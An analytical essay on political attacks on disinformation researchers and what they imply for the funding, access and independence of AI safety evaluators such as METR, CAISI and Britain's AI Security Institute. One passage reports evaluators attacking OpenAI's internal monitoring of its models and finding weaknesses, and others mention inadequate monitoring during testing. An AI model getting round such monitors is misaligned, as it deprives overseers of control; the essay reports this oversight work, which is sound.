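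Nearly two dozen of the cancelled projects dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled machinery or a cybersecurity scholarship scheme. Disinformation research was therefore at most about a twentieth of the list, and many more grants concerned science education. The count soon rose, and by mid-May The New York Times was reporting that scores of misinformation grants had been cancelled.

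NSF said it would not support research on how to fight misinformation if the research "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reported that the statement cited Trump's executive order of 20 January on federal censorship. NSF also wanted to spend taxpayers' money efficiently. Its spokesman would not tell Zimmer and Miller (2025) how many awards it had ended or what part DOGE had played in ending them.

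The words "could be used to" matter because a researcher can show that a project censored nobody, but can't show that nobody will ever use its findings to censor. An official could apply the same test to a study of dangerous AI abilities, since someone could use the findings to justify keeping a model from the public.

One cancelled award paid for Maddy Jalbert's postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Washington. She was eight months into it and was testing ways to counter online misinformation, according to a post of hers quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Scientists' attempts to appeal failed because NSF had announced that it would not review appeals, the American Institute of Physics reported.

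A year later the total had reached 1,752 terminated NSF grants, worth about $1.4 billion across all subjects, according to *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* (Griffin, 2026). Science education lost $888 million of that. The social, behavioural and economic sciences lost 320 grants worth $91 million, an average of about $284,000 each.

Courts restored some researchers' grants but not others. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, finding that it was probably unlawful to end them with form letters that gave no individual explanation. In August a New York judge refused a similar request from sixteen states. The Supreme Court then ruled, in a dispute over medical research grants, that such claims for money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but generally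 can't order an agency to reinstate a grant, and a case there could take years, by which time a laboratory may have no staff left.

### Closed government offices and the order against Chris Krebs

The government also closed the offices that researchers had dealt with. The State Department's Global Engagement Center lost its legal authority in December 2024, when Congress declined to renew it, and Rubio closed its smaller successor the following April. Jackson and Iyer reported that he accused the Biden administration of spending millions to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". But the centre dated from 2016, and Trump's first administration had kept it.

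By the same account, CISA put 130 employees on leave and reviewed its election security work, especially its work on false claims. It also stopped paying for the Center for Internet Security's election information-sharing centre, which had relayed local officials' complaints to the platforms in 2020. The cut affected both reports of counterfeit voting sites and more contestable reports about ballots.

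On 9 April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum about Chris Krebs, who had run CISA until Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for saying that the election had been secure. The memorandum called Krebs a "bad-faith actor", revoked his security clearance and ordered a review of CISA's work over the previous six years. It also told agencies to suspend clearances held by people at organisations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne.

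SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the direct damage was small. Krebs still resigned within a week, saying he wanted to fight the order without involving the company. The order had put pressure on him through his employer. Any company with government business could now see that its other employees might lose their clearances if it hired someone the president disliked.

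An AI evaluator that tests only commercial models has little to fear from the loss of security clearances. An evaluator that helps with the government's classified test of cyber abilities needs cleared staff, and so does a research institute like RAND. Those organisations would have to think about whom they employ as well as what they publish.

### What the platforms withdrew

Companies had begun to withdraw well before Trump returned to office. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed about half its workforce. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% and its trust and safety engineers by 80%. Meta, Google and Amazon also cut those teams. Politics was only part of the reason. All of these companies were cutting staff in other departments too, and safety teams are easy to cut when money is short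 because they bring in no easily measured revenue.

Meta's decision in January 2025 to end its fact-checking programme in the United States was more plainly political. Zuckerberg announced thirteen days before Trump's inauguration that notes written by users would replace the programme. Meta had paid about ten American organisations to check posts, and the programme stopped that April. One of them belonged to the Daily Caller, a conservative publisher, so the cut also took money from a fact-checker that Republicans might have trusted.

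Researchers had meanwhile lost much of their access to platform data. On 14 August 2024, less than three months before the presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access through a university or nonprofit, and most newsrooms don't qualify.

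From 2021 Twitter let approved academics download ten million tweets a month for free. In 2023 it ended free access and reportedly asked at least $42,000 a month for large volumes of data, or $504,000 a year. That is nearly twice the average value of the social science grants NSF later cancelled, so a team that kept its grant could still be unable to afford the data for its study.

The European Union's Digital Services Act partly makes up for lost access by requiring the largest platforms to give data to qualified researchers. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such researchers. In the United States, AI evaluators have no comparable right to examine a model.

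### Visas for researchers and campaigners

Eighteen days after that fine, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, who had overseen the European law as a commissioner, from entering the United States. It also barred Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two heads of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Rubio used a provision of immigration law that lets him exclude foreigners whose presence he thinks would harm American foreign policy.

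Ahmed was already a permanent resident of the United States, so the decision put him at risk of deportation. He sued, and on 25 December a judge in New York temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The broader visa policy on moderators and fact-checkers was in force for about seven months before a court suspended it while the case continued. During that time, foreign researchers had to weigh attending a conference, taking a job or travelling home against the risk of being refused entry.

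AI safety employs many foreigners, especially at companies and nonprofits around San Francisco. The instructions to consulates reportedly listed work in online safety and compliance as well as content moderation. An officer could easily read those terms to include someone who builds safeguards for a chatbot. If the government wins the case, it could apply the policy to AI safety workers without rewriting it.

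### Where AI safety's money comes from

If NSF withdrew from AI safety altogether, some university groups would suffer but the largest organisations would hardly notice. Published figures from private donors give a sense of the scale:

| Period | Source and recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants | $28 million |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's call for technical proposals | About $40 million |
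| February to August 2026 | All donors' commitments to METR | About $71 million |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million |

The figures for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, come from records copied by Longterm Wiki. They exclude its policy grants and any grants it had not yet published. According to Longterm Wiki, 68% of the 2024 money went to evaluations and benchmarks. The METR figure comes from its *Updates* and counts pledges, some of which donors may pay over several years. Even so, METR raised two and a half times as much in six months as Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, had recorded for all technical safety grants in 2024.

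Rough estimates from 2023 and 2024 put Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic spending on AI safety at more than half. There doesn't appear to be a reliable total for 2026, so its exact current share is unknown. It provides a very large share of some budgets. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026 alone. If that donor lost interest, Epoch AI would have to shrink or find several new ones.

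METR's published list of donors does not include Coefficient Giving, but there is an indirect link. METR's first large funding came through Canary, a collaboration with RAND that attracted about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a $10 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND for its work on Canary.

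Evaluators have made different choices about money from the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the nonprofit got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It had taken nothing from the companies and had done no paid evaluations. METR refuses such gifts from employees. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It won't take payment that depends on the result, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

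Transluce's openness is admirable, but 38% is a large share. Its policy bars donors from giving it instructions, yet a finding that lowered Anthropic's value would also reduce what some of them could give the next year. Fees at least come with a contract that readers can ask about.

### CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute

The American institute nearly met the same fate as the disinformation offices. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the moves that lend some support to Sacks's complaint about Biden's staff. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His complaint applied the language of the campaign against disinformation research to a body that tested AI models.

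But the administration kept the institute, and by May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five leading developers. The new name and a focus on national security gave Republicans a version of the work they could support. Jackson and Iyer predicted that changes of vocabulary would not protect anyone, but this one may have helped CAISI. In return, the institute gave up its independence from the administration's priorities, and perhaps its freedom to publish, if the reports that alarmed Senator Budd are right. With an operating budget of $15 million, CAISI is also far smaller than several of the private organisations it works alongside.

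Britain made a similar change four months earlier. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Adam Beaumont, who had led AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, later became interim director. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year, more than five times CAISI's.

British government money, which METR already receives, therefore offers American evaluators some protection from Washington. It might also bring a new accusation, since a critic who objects to European rules on American platforms could just as easily object to a foreign government paying for tests of American models.

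### Safety staff inside the AI companies

Safety researchers at AI companies depend on their employer's support, as Twitter's trust and safety staff did. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team the following May, without any politician asking it to, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

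In October 2026, the dismissals of three individual safety researchers at OpenAI reached Congress. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats about the three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly fired them after checking their personal phones and finding self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

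OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with its decision. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Nobody without access to the messages can settle this, and perhaps nobody can if the messages were automatically deleted. A company may reasonably forbid employees to discuss unreleased models over channels it can't inspect. But cautious people also use disappearing messages for private conversations, so using them doesn't prove that anyone leaked anything.

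The Democrats made a stronger point in their letter of 29 October by citing a report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The Democrats said OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings in its earlier answer to Congress, and asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to outside safety groups.

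Much of what outside evaluators learn begins with conversations like these. If employees conclude that they may lose their jobs for talking to a friend at METR, evaluators will depend more on what companies formally agree to show them.

### What METR can see inside Anthropic

Anthropic's offer of October 2026 is the most generous formal agreement of that kind so far. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees got company computers, desks in the office and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can watch how the company trains models and how its safeguards perform, whereas earlier evaluators mostly tested finished products. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

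Some material stays off limits, including customers' data, lawyers' confidential advice and the internal design of the models. Anthropic explained that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that details of a model's design could do great damage if leaked but seldom matter for assessing risk. The six work under enforceable contracts, and METR must keep their work separate from the rest of its staff.

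Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its findings, without approval, after redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | The same as in tier 2 |

Only METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, but it can require redactions in the agreed categories and makes the final decision on what falls into them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reported. METR may say whether it thought a redaction was justified and how much access it actually had. Readers therefore depend on METR to tell them whether Anthropic hid something important.

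This is better than what METR had before. Any of the four companies in its early 2026 pilot could have withdrawn at any point for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies could also redact anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to the conclusions. But METR kept control of the final text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication for information, not approval.

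The new terms may not yet apply to everything METR publishes. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's November assessment, which sounds broader than a few agreed categories. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason for removing so much.

Anthropic can end METR's access, which it describes as voluntary and which no law requires. METR could also leave, but it would lose much more than Anthropic would. Anthropic might have legitimate grounds for stopping. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and probed its systems, although it believed they reached nothing sensitive. The FTC's interest in METR's files gives company lawyers another reason to worry.

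春夏冬 reports that Anthropic wants the money to come eventually from governments or from a fund with several contributors, but neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while it has discussed trying out parts of the embedded work with METR and other nonprofits at the evaluators' own expense. This keeps Anthropic's money out of METR's accounts, though it looks odd that METR's donors pay for people to check on a company far richer than all of them combined.

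### Is METR a meaningful check?

The harshest critic of the plan is SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI. Gyges (2026) answered *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. The essay appeared in mid-September, a month before Anthropic published its terms, and responded to Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators the way supervisors work inside banks. Gyges thought that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it had no authority Anthropic could not take away.

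Some of the evidence that METR is close to AI companies comes from METR itself, which had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail financial auditors' rules on personal relationships. Money adds to the problem, because developers let METR use their models free, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars, and Open Philanthropy funded the organisation METR grew out of.

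Gyges goes beyond the evidence in suggesting that the $10 million for RAND was probably meant to end up at METR. Gyges's essay acknowledges that this can't be proved, and the public record shows only a gift for RAND's own work on Canary. Free access to models is hard to avoid, because an evaluator has to run a model thousands of times to test it, and paying full price would only move donors' money to Anthropic. METR could, however, publish the value of the free use it receives from each company.

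Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a more careful version of the same argument. He maps how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, how the charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He then applies METR's own test, under which a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. He invites readers to imagine the same structure with oil companies in place of AI companies. The comparison is fair, since most people would want to know more before trusting a "Cleaner Futures" institute funded by Shell's early investors.

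The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a written independence standard with a checklist that records whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing. In his follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that this misses recent jobs and job offers. One evaluator on METR's November assessment had been discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare interests from the previous four years.

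Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide them. But disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Taking the person in those talks off the assessment would have done so at little cost, and this is the easiest of the critics' complaints to fix. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would also be cheap compared with $71 million.

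Neither critic shows that these ties changed a finding, and METR's recent reports suggest that it is willing to annoy Anthropic. In October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had not accepted that they had.

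That is better evidence of independence than any policy document. But METR agreed both times that the immediate risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep running and Anthropic disagrees.

The complaint that METR has too few staff depends partly on what people expect it to do. METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people with good access can't watch everything Anthropic does, but they can check whether its account of its safeguards is true, much as bank examiners inspect a sample of loans. METR also needs people for its work at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. More money will help, but the people who can do this work are the ones AI companies most want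 to hire.

Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor works for the government and can impose penalties, while METR can only publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying it had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. That statement concerned informal tests of much older models, so it doesn't excuse Amodei's 2026 comparison with banking. But Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison a malicious lie. Amodei proposed the evaluators as a way to verify companies' promises, and evaluators whom a company can shut out are still useful until it does so. The public would also learn something from the company's decision to shut them out.

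Having several evaluators would help. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for companies to admit more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, since it sells services built on Anthropic's models. In November, OpenAI chose the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but he is right that the forum's standard would not clearly forbid the arrangement. METR looks fairly independent compared with Accenture and Goodfire.

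California may eventually give evaluators some of the authority they lack. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state passed a law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would stop Anthropic from withdrawing access at will. It would also give evaluators more power over developers' products, and so give developers more reason to attack them.

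### What private money costs

Private donors protect AI safety from the kind of cut that ended Jalbert's fellowship. A new administration with different priorities cannot cancel a gift from the Packard Foundation to METR. The government could threaten a foundation's tax exemption, but federal law forbids the president from ordering an audit of a particular taxpayer, and revoking an exemption takes time and the foundation can challenge it in court.

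Critics, however, can use a list of donors to allege financial ties. In a widely argued version of this charge on X, Bass (2026) claimed that METR was effectively "on Anthropic's payroll" because Moskovitz's foundation held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock. METR's published donors don't include that foundation, and a donation from an Anthropic shareholder is not a payment from Anthropic. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund does support METR, and much of the fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic. It is therefore reasonable to worry about donors who grow richer as Anthropic grows, even if Bass's accusation is overstated.

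Private money is still better for AI safety on balance, because public money did not protect disinformation researchers from the same accusation. Critics treated their federal grants as proof that the government was running a censorship network, and then the government cancelled the grants. AI safety's private donors also attract suspicion, but they are unlikely to side with the people who spread it.

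The bigger weakness is that much of the money comes from a few wealthy donors, some of whose fortunes are tied to the companies being evaluated. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, the groups that evaluate it could lose funding just as the company came under pressure to cut corners. Donors with no stake in AI, such as those METR has begun to attract, reduce that risk more than another conflict-of-interest policy would.

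Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. If governments paid evaluators through direct grants, they could cancel those grants, as the NSF did to disinformation researchers in April 2025. A compulsory fee on AI developers would be safer. The board that oversees American auditors is already funded by fees that public companies and brokers have to pay by law, although the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its budget every year.

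## What the pressure did to the field, and which protections held

Stanford and the University of Washington led the Election Integrity Partnership, and House Republicans and private plaintiffs pursued both. By the summer of 2024, Stanford's research group had lost most of its staff and stopped studying elections, while Washington's group covered that year's election with a team of 30. This contrast is some of the best evidence on what protects researchers, although comparing two universities can't establish much.

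### How the Stanford Internet Observatory shrank

Alex Stamos, the observatory's founding director, stepped down in November 2023. Stanford let Renée DiResta's contract run out in June 2024, and another employee's contract expired the same month, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Other members of the eight-person team were told to look for jobs elsewhere. The Washington Post's *Stanford’s top disinformation research group collapses under pressure* reported that the three remaining employees would either leave or find roles at the university's Cyber Policy Center.

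Conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, Platformer reported. The activist group Project Veritas brought a defamation suit in 2021 over a blog post, and a judge dismissed it the next year, according to GeekWire. By June 2024, two other lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars, according to a source quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). Platformer reported that Jim Jordan's committee also included undergraduates in its document requests and published students' names, which exposed them to threats.

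Michigan Public reported that the observatory also struggled to raise money. Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, doubted that donors were the main problem. The researchers and funders he interviewed said that foundations had stayed more loyal than expected, while nervous universities were declining to raise funds for the work. Both could be right, because a foundation can keep supporting a subject while avoiding a laboratory that its university seems unsure about keeping. Neither Michigan Public nor Jackson names a donor who left or gives the size of the shortfall.

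Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said that work on child safety would continue under new leadership, along with a journal, a conference and a teaching consortium. That was true, but Stanford did not mention elections, which Platformer reported the laboratory would no longer study. Stanford kept the parts of the programme that few politicians objected to.

Jackson puts most of the blame on Stanford, which he thinks decided that the observatory was no longer worth the cost. But Stamos and DiResta thanked the university for defending their work, including at the Supreme Court. Stanford paid to defend its researchers' past work and fought the Hines lawsuit until Judge Doughty dismissed it in 2026, but it stopped employing the people who might have continued that work. Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!" when the news came out.

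### Why Washington's centre lasted

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public had about 20 people working on online rumours in June 2024. By October its rapid research team had 30 professors, graduates and undergraduates working in shifts, according to InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks*. The university gave Kate Starbird, the centre's co-founder, one of its most prestigious awards in the same month that Stanford's group broke up. The award required little of the university and showed her critics that it did not regard her as an embarrassment.

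Job security probably mattered more. Starbird is a professor, while DiResta was on a contract that Stanford could choose not to renew. To dismiss a tenured professor, a university has to give reasons and defend them. Washington's centre also had several funders, so no single donor could close it by leaving. *Towards Incorporating Researcher Safety into Information Integrity Research Ethics* (Schafer and Starbird, 2023) acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and the Election Trust Initiative.

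Stanford's group was also more exposed than Washington's. It had founded the partnership, kept its tickets and led the Virality Project, so Jordan had more reason to focus on it. Washington's group might not have withstood the same pressure, and Stanford's might have survived it if its director had had tenure.

The University of Washington's research programme survived, but it shrank. In 2020 its researchers could map how a conspiracy film spread through millions of tweets. By 2024 they could download only 10,000 tweets a day and had mostly stopped studying Facebook. To study TikTok, they set up phones, lingered on left-wing or right-wing videos and recorded what the app showed them next. Starbird told InvestigateWest that she was "literally afraid" to say on the record how X had changed, because someone might use her words against her team. She also no longer had enough data to measure the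 change.

The Center for an Informed Public also outlasted the grant cuts of 2025. Late that year it was still promoting its members' work, including an article about attacks on Wikipedia.

### Surveys of harassment and abandoned work

Two surveys indicate how common threats are. Between July and October 2024, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveyed fact-checkers, journalists and academics who work against disinformation. In 2025, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which later sued over the visa policy, surveyed researchers who study technology's effects. *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, from CAAD, describes the Coalition survey's sample, and *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, from the AoIR mailing list, gives its main findings.

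Other surveys provide a comparison. johansen.se's *Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation* reposts a study of scientists in general. Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* covers political scientists, and Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) covers all disciplines.

| Who answered | Number | Finding |
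|---|---|---|
| Europeans who work against disinformation, 2024 | Not given in EDMO's summary | 66% had experienced hostile acts |
| Technology researchers in 45 countries, 2025 | Nearly 500 | Nearly 70% reported safety or security threats |
| Scientists in six fields worldwide | More than 2,000 | 41% reported harassment or intimidation over five years |
| Political scientists, April 2025 | 760 | A fifth were avoiding some research topics |
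| Researchers at US institutions, autumn 2025 | 4,003 | 20% had avoided topics because of state laws and policies |

Disinformation researchers seem to face more hostility than scientists in general, but the gap is smaller than the 66% figure alone suggests. The survey questions differed, and people who have been threatened are more likely to answer a survey about threats. The frequency of abuse also matters. Thomas (2024) reports in *Fact checkers at increasing risk of abuse, report says* that 29% of EDMO's respondents experienced abuse at least weekly, while 44% experienced it rarely, sporadically or never. Trolling was the most common kind, and a rude reply is much easier to live with than having a stranger post your address.

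The evidence on abandoned work is weaker, because both surveys mainly cover threats and obstacles rather than dropped topics. The effect of the campaign against disinformation research is even harder to isolate in the general surveys. If a fifth of American researchers in every discipline avoid some topics, a disinformation scholar who does the same may be reacting to state laws or wider cuts. Ithaka S+R found that 8% of its respondents, from a wide range of fields, had lost a federal grant in 2025.

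Interviews come closer to showing what research the campaign prevented. Jackson heard that some academics had withheld finished papers after their universities said they might not cover legal costs. Only about a dozen prominent researchers had been named in lawsuits by then, so most of the people who held back were reacting to what might happen. Starbird told Jordan's committee that she would have left the field if she had children. Dannagal Young of the University of Delaware told Times Higher Education that graduate students in her department had seen what happened to others who did this research and had chosen different subjects. Nobody knows how many papers or careers were affected.

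Young also insisted that researchers were "still in the game", and Jonathan Turley, a George Washington University law professor and one of their critics, agreed. He said in 2023 that whenever opponents dealt with one government-funded project, "another grant pops up". That was accurate at the time, but no longer was after the National Science Foundation's cuts in 2025.

### What a count of university posts can show

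In *The Global Decline of Research Communications in the Disinformation Field*, Shultz (2025) tried to measure directly how much less institutions were saying about the subject. He collected posts on X by universities and academic journals between June 2024 and June 2025, leaving out institutions that study only disinformation and related subjects, and searched them for words such as "disinformation", "fake news" and "polarization". After the presidential election of 5 November 2024, American universities posted about these subjects at 17–23% of the earlier rate. Posts by journals and foreign universities declined less. Posts about cancer, diabetes and similar subjects did not fall, so the universities had not simply stopped posting.

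Politics is only one possible explanation for this striking decline. Universities naturally discuss election falsehoods more before an election than after it, and cancer research has no such cycle. The same count around the 2020 election would be a better comparison. The numbers are also small. Public universities contributed only 63 posts in a year, so a few busy weeks before the vote could shift the result considerably. Some researchers have also stopped using the word "disinformation", as The Japan Times reported, so a keyword search can miss posts about the same subject.

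Shultz works for the American Sunlight Project, which Nina Jankowicz co-founded after the government abandoned the board she was to run. That gives him a stake in the answer, though he published his method and list of accounts for others to check. His result is consistent with a chilling effect, but the end of an election campaign would explain it almost as well.

Other losses also have mixed causes. Facebook began to restrict researchers' access to its data after 2018, when Democrats criticised it over a company that had harvested users' profiles to help Trump's campaign. Reddit raised its prices for data partly because AI companies were taking it for free. Even if Republicans had ignored the field, researchers would probably have lost much of their access by 2024.

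### Attacks in Europe

The accusations reached Europe quickly. In May 2024 Liber-net, a venture associated with Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, held a meeting of "digital rights dissenters" in Catalonia, Jackson reported. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, collected four European cases:

- In France, someone sued a researcher for defamation over statements about foreign influence networks, and the researcher won.
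- In Poland, attackers accused staff at the research institute NASK of bias and foreign allegiance after the 2025 election, and posted their faces and personal details online.
- In Latvia, officials asked the nonprofit Re:Baltica about its funding and how it chose its subjects, after it had investigated election interference and political finance.
- In Hungary, a bill would have classed fact-checkers and their funders as foreign agents, put them on watch lists and taken away their government funding.

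HIIG's author sees a coordinated strategy that began in fringe American circles. The Catalan meeting and the shared vocabulary suggest that Europeans borrowed from Americans. Coordination is harder to show, and Hungary's government did not need an American example. It had passed a law against foreign-funded groups in 2017, years before anyone spoke of a censorship industrial complex.

HIIG wants emergency legal help, wider use of the EU's rules against abusive lawsuits, and grants that include a promise to defend researchers who come under attack. The lawsuit rules would help someone like the French researcher but not Re:Baltica, which faced a government inquiry rather than a lawsuit. Ireland has tried something more modest, giving media workers dedicated police hotlines and regular meetings with the police to discuss threats.

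### Legal help and the support of an employer

American foundations set up a legal fund for disinformation researchers, which the Miami Foundation runs with advice from the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to Jackson, most researchers who contacted it wanted advice about threats, and the few who faced lawsuits got free representation. The fund worked as intended, but it did not reassure the academics who withheld finished papers. They needed a promise before publication that someone would pay if they were sued. The Knight Foundation gives its grantees roughly that kind of support.

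An AI safety fund could copy this at moderate cost. If reviewing 60,000 messages for one official demand costs $360,000, a $5 million pool could pay for about 14 such reviews. That pool might not cover one fight on Stanford's scale, so the larger groups would also need their own reserves.

Money for lawyers can't replace an employer that is prepared for attacks on its researchers. Schafer and Starbird describe a team that strangers harassed while it was recruiting participants for a study on abortion. The team's institution had no plan for this, and its support was patchy. *The Future of Research on Social Technologies* (2024), a report from a computing workshop, warns that students and people outside traditional institutions may get less protection than faculty. That warning applies strongly to AI safety, which relies on short fellowships and small nonprofits. METR, for example, has no university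 support to lose, but it also has no tenure system or large legal department.

### Answering critics or staying quiet

Starbird wrote that the Washington team at first stepped back from public work and declined interviews in 2023 while its members tried to understand what was happening. Their silence left their accusers unopposed. Stanford rebutted the claim about 22 million tweets within days, but Doughty still repeated a version of it four months later.

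Answering an accusation also doesn't settle it for good. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes how Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, revived the case against the Election Integrity Partnership in 2026 with screenshots of old government documents. DiResta replied with links to the full documents, most of which she says Jordan had released three years earlier. By her account, even the pro-Trump influencer who got the material from Rogers called it "nothingburgers".

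DiResta isn't neutral, but readers who have the whole document can check her account against it. She used the same method against the writer Andrew Lowenthal, whom she accuses of helping Taibbi cut a student's email in half and misrepresent it. But in *The Many Lies of Andrew Lowenthal*, she also calls answering every critic "exhausting and often counterproductive". An evaluator could reasonably ignore most insults and answer only false claims of fact that an official or a judge might repeat.

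Researchers who are being sued or investigated may need others to answer critics for them. DiResta felt unable to respond fully while Doughty was hearing her case, and lawyers tell most defendants to say little. Jackson therefore asks researchers who are not under threat to speak for those who are. AI safety groups could agree in advance on who would publish a correction if the FTC or a plaintiff's lawyers silenced one of them. However, a joint response would give critics another reason to allege that the groups form a network.

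### Giving up reports to platforms

By December 2023 the Washington centre had stopped telling social media companies about false posts. It kept studying rumours as they spread and published its findings for anyone to use, including the companies. Starbird told Times Higher Education that political pressure had "frozen communications" between the two sides.

This addressed the objection of the more careful critics. Turley said nobody would object to an academic focusing on misinformation, but he opposed projects that worked with governments and companies to combat it. Other opponents objected to the research itself. Jordan's committee called the whole field a "pseudoscience", and the National Science Foundation cancelled Maddy Jalbert's fellowship at Washington long after the reports had ended.

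Mike Wagner had a similar experience at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. His team was building a tool to help journalists find clusters of false claims and reply with accurate information. It did not ask platforms to remove anything. Jordan still sent Wagner a letter in August 2023 and a subpoena in September. The committee said it wrote only to groups with a federal connection to the moderation of speech, and Wagner's connection was a science grant. By December the team had renamed the project from Course Correct to Chime, and Wagner hoped the new name would make its purpose harder to misread.

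The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University had an easier time. Darren Linvill, its co-director, called its work "more apolitical". He testified in the summer of 2023 and thought the conversation went well. By December, he had not heard from Congress again. With $3.8 million from the Knight Foundation and another $3.8 million from Clemson, the hub was adding staff while Stanford's group declined. Choosing less partisan subjects may have helped the hub, but Clemson's own funding helped at least as much.

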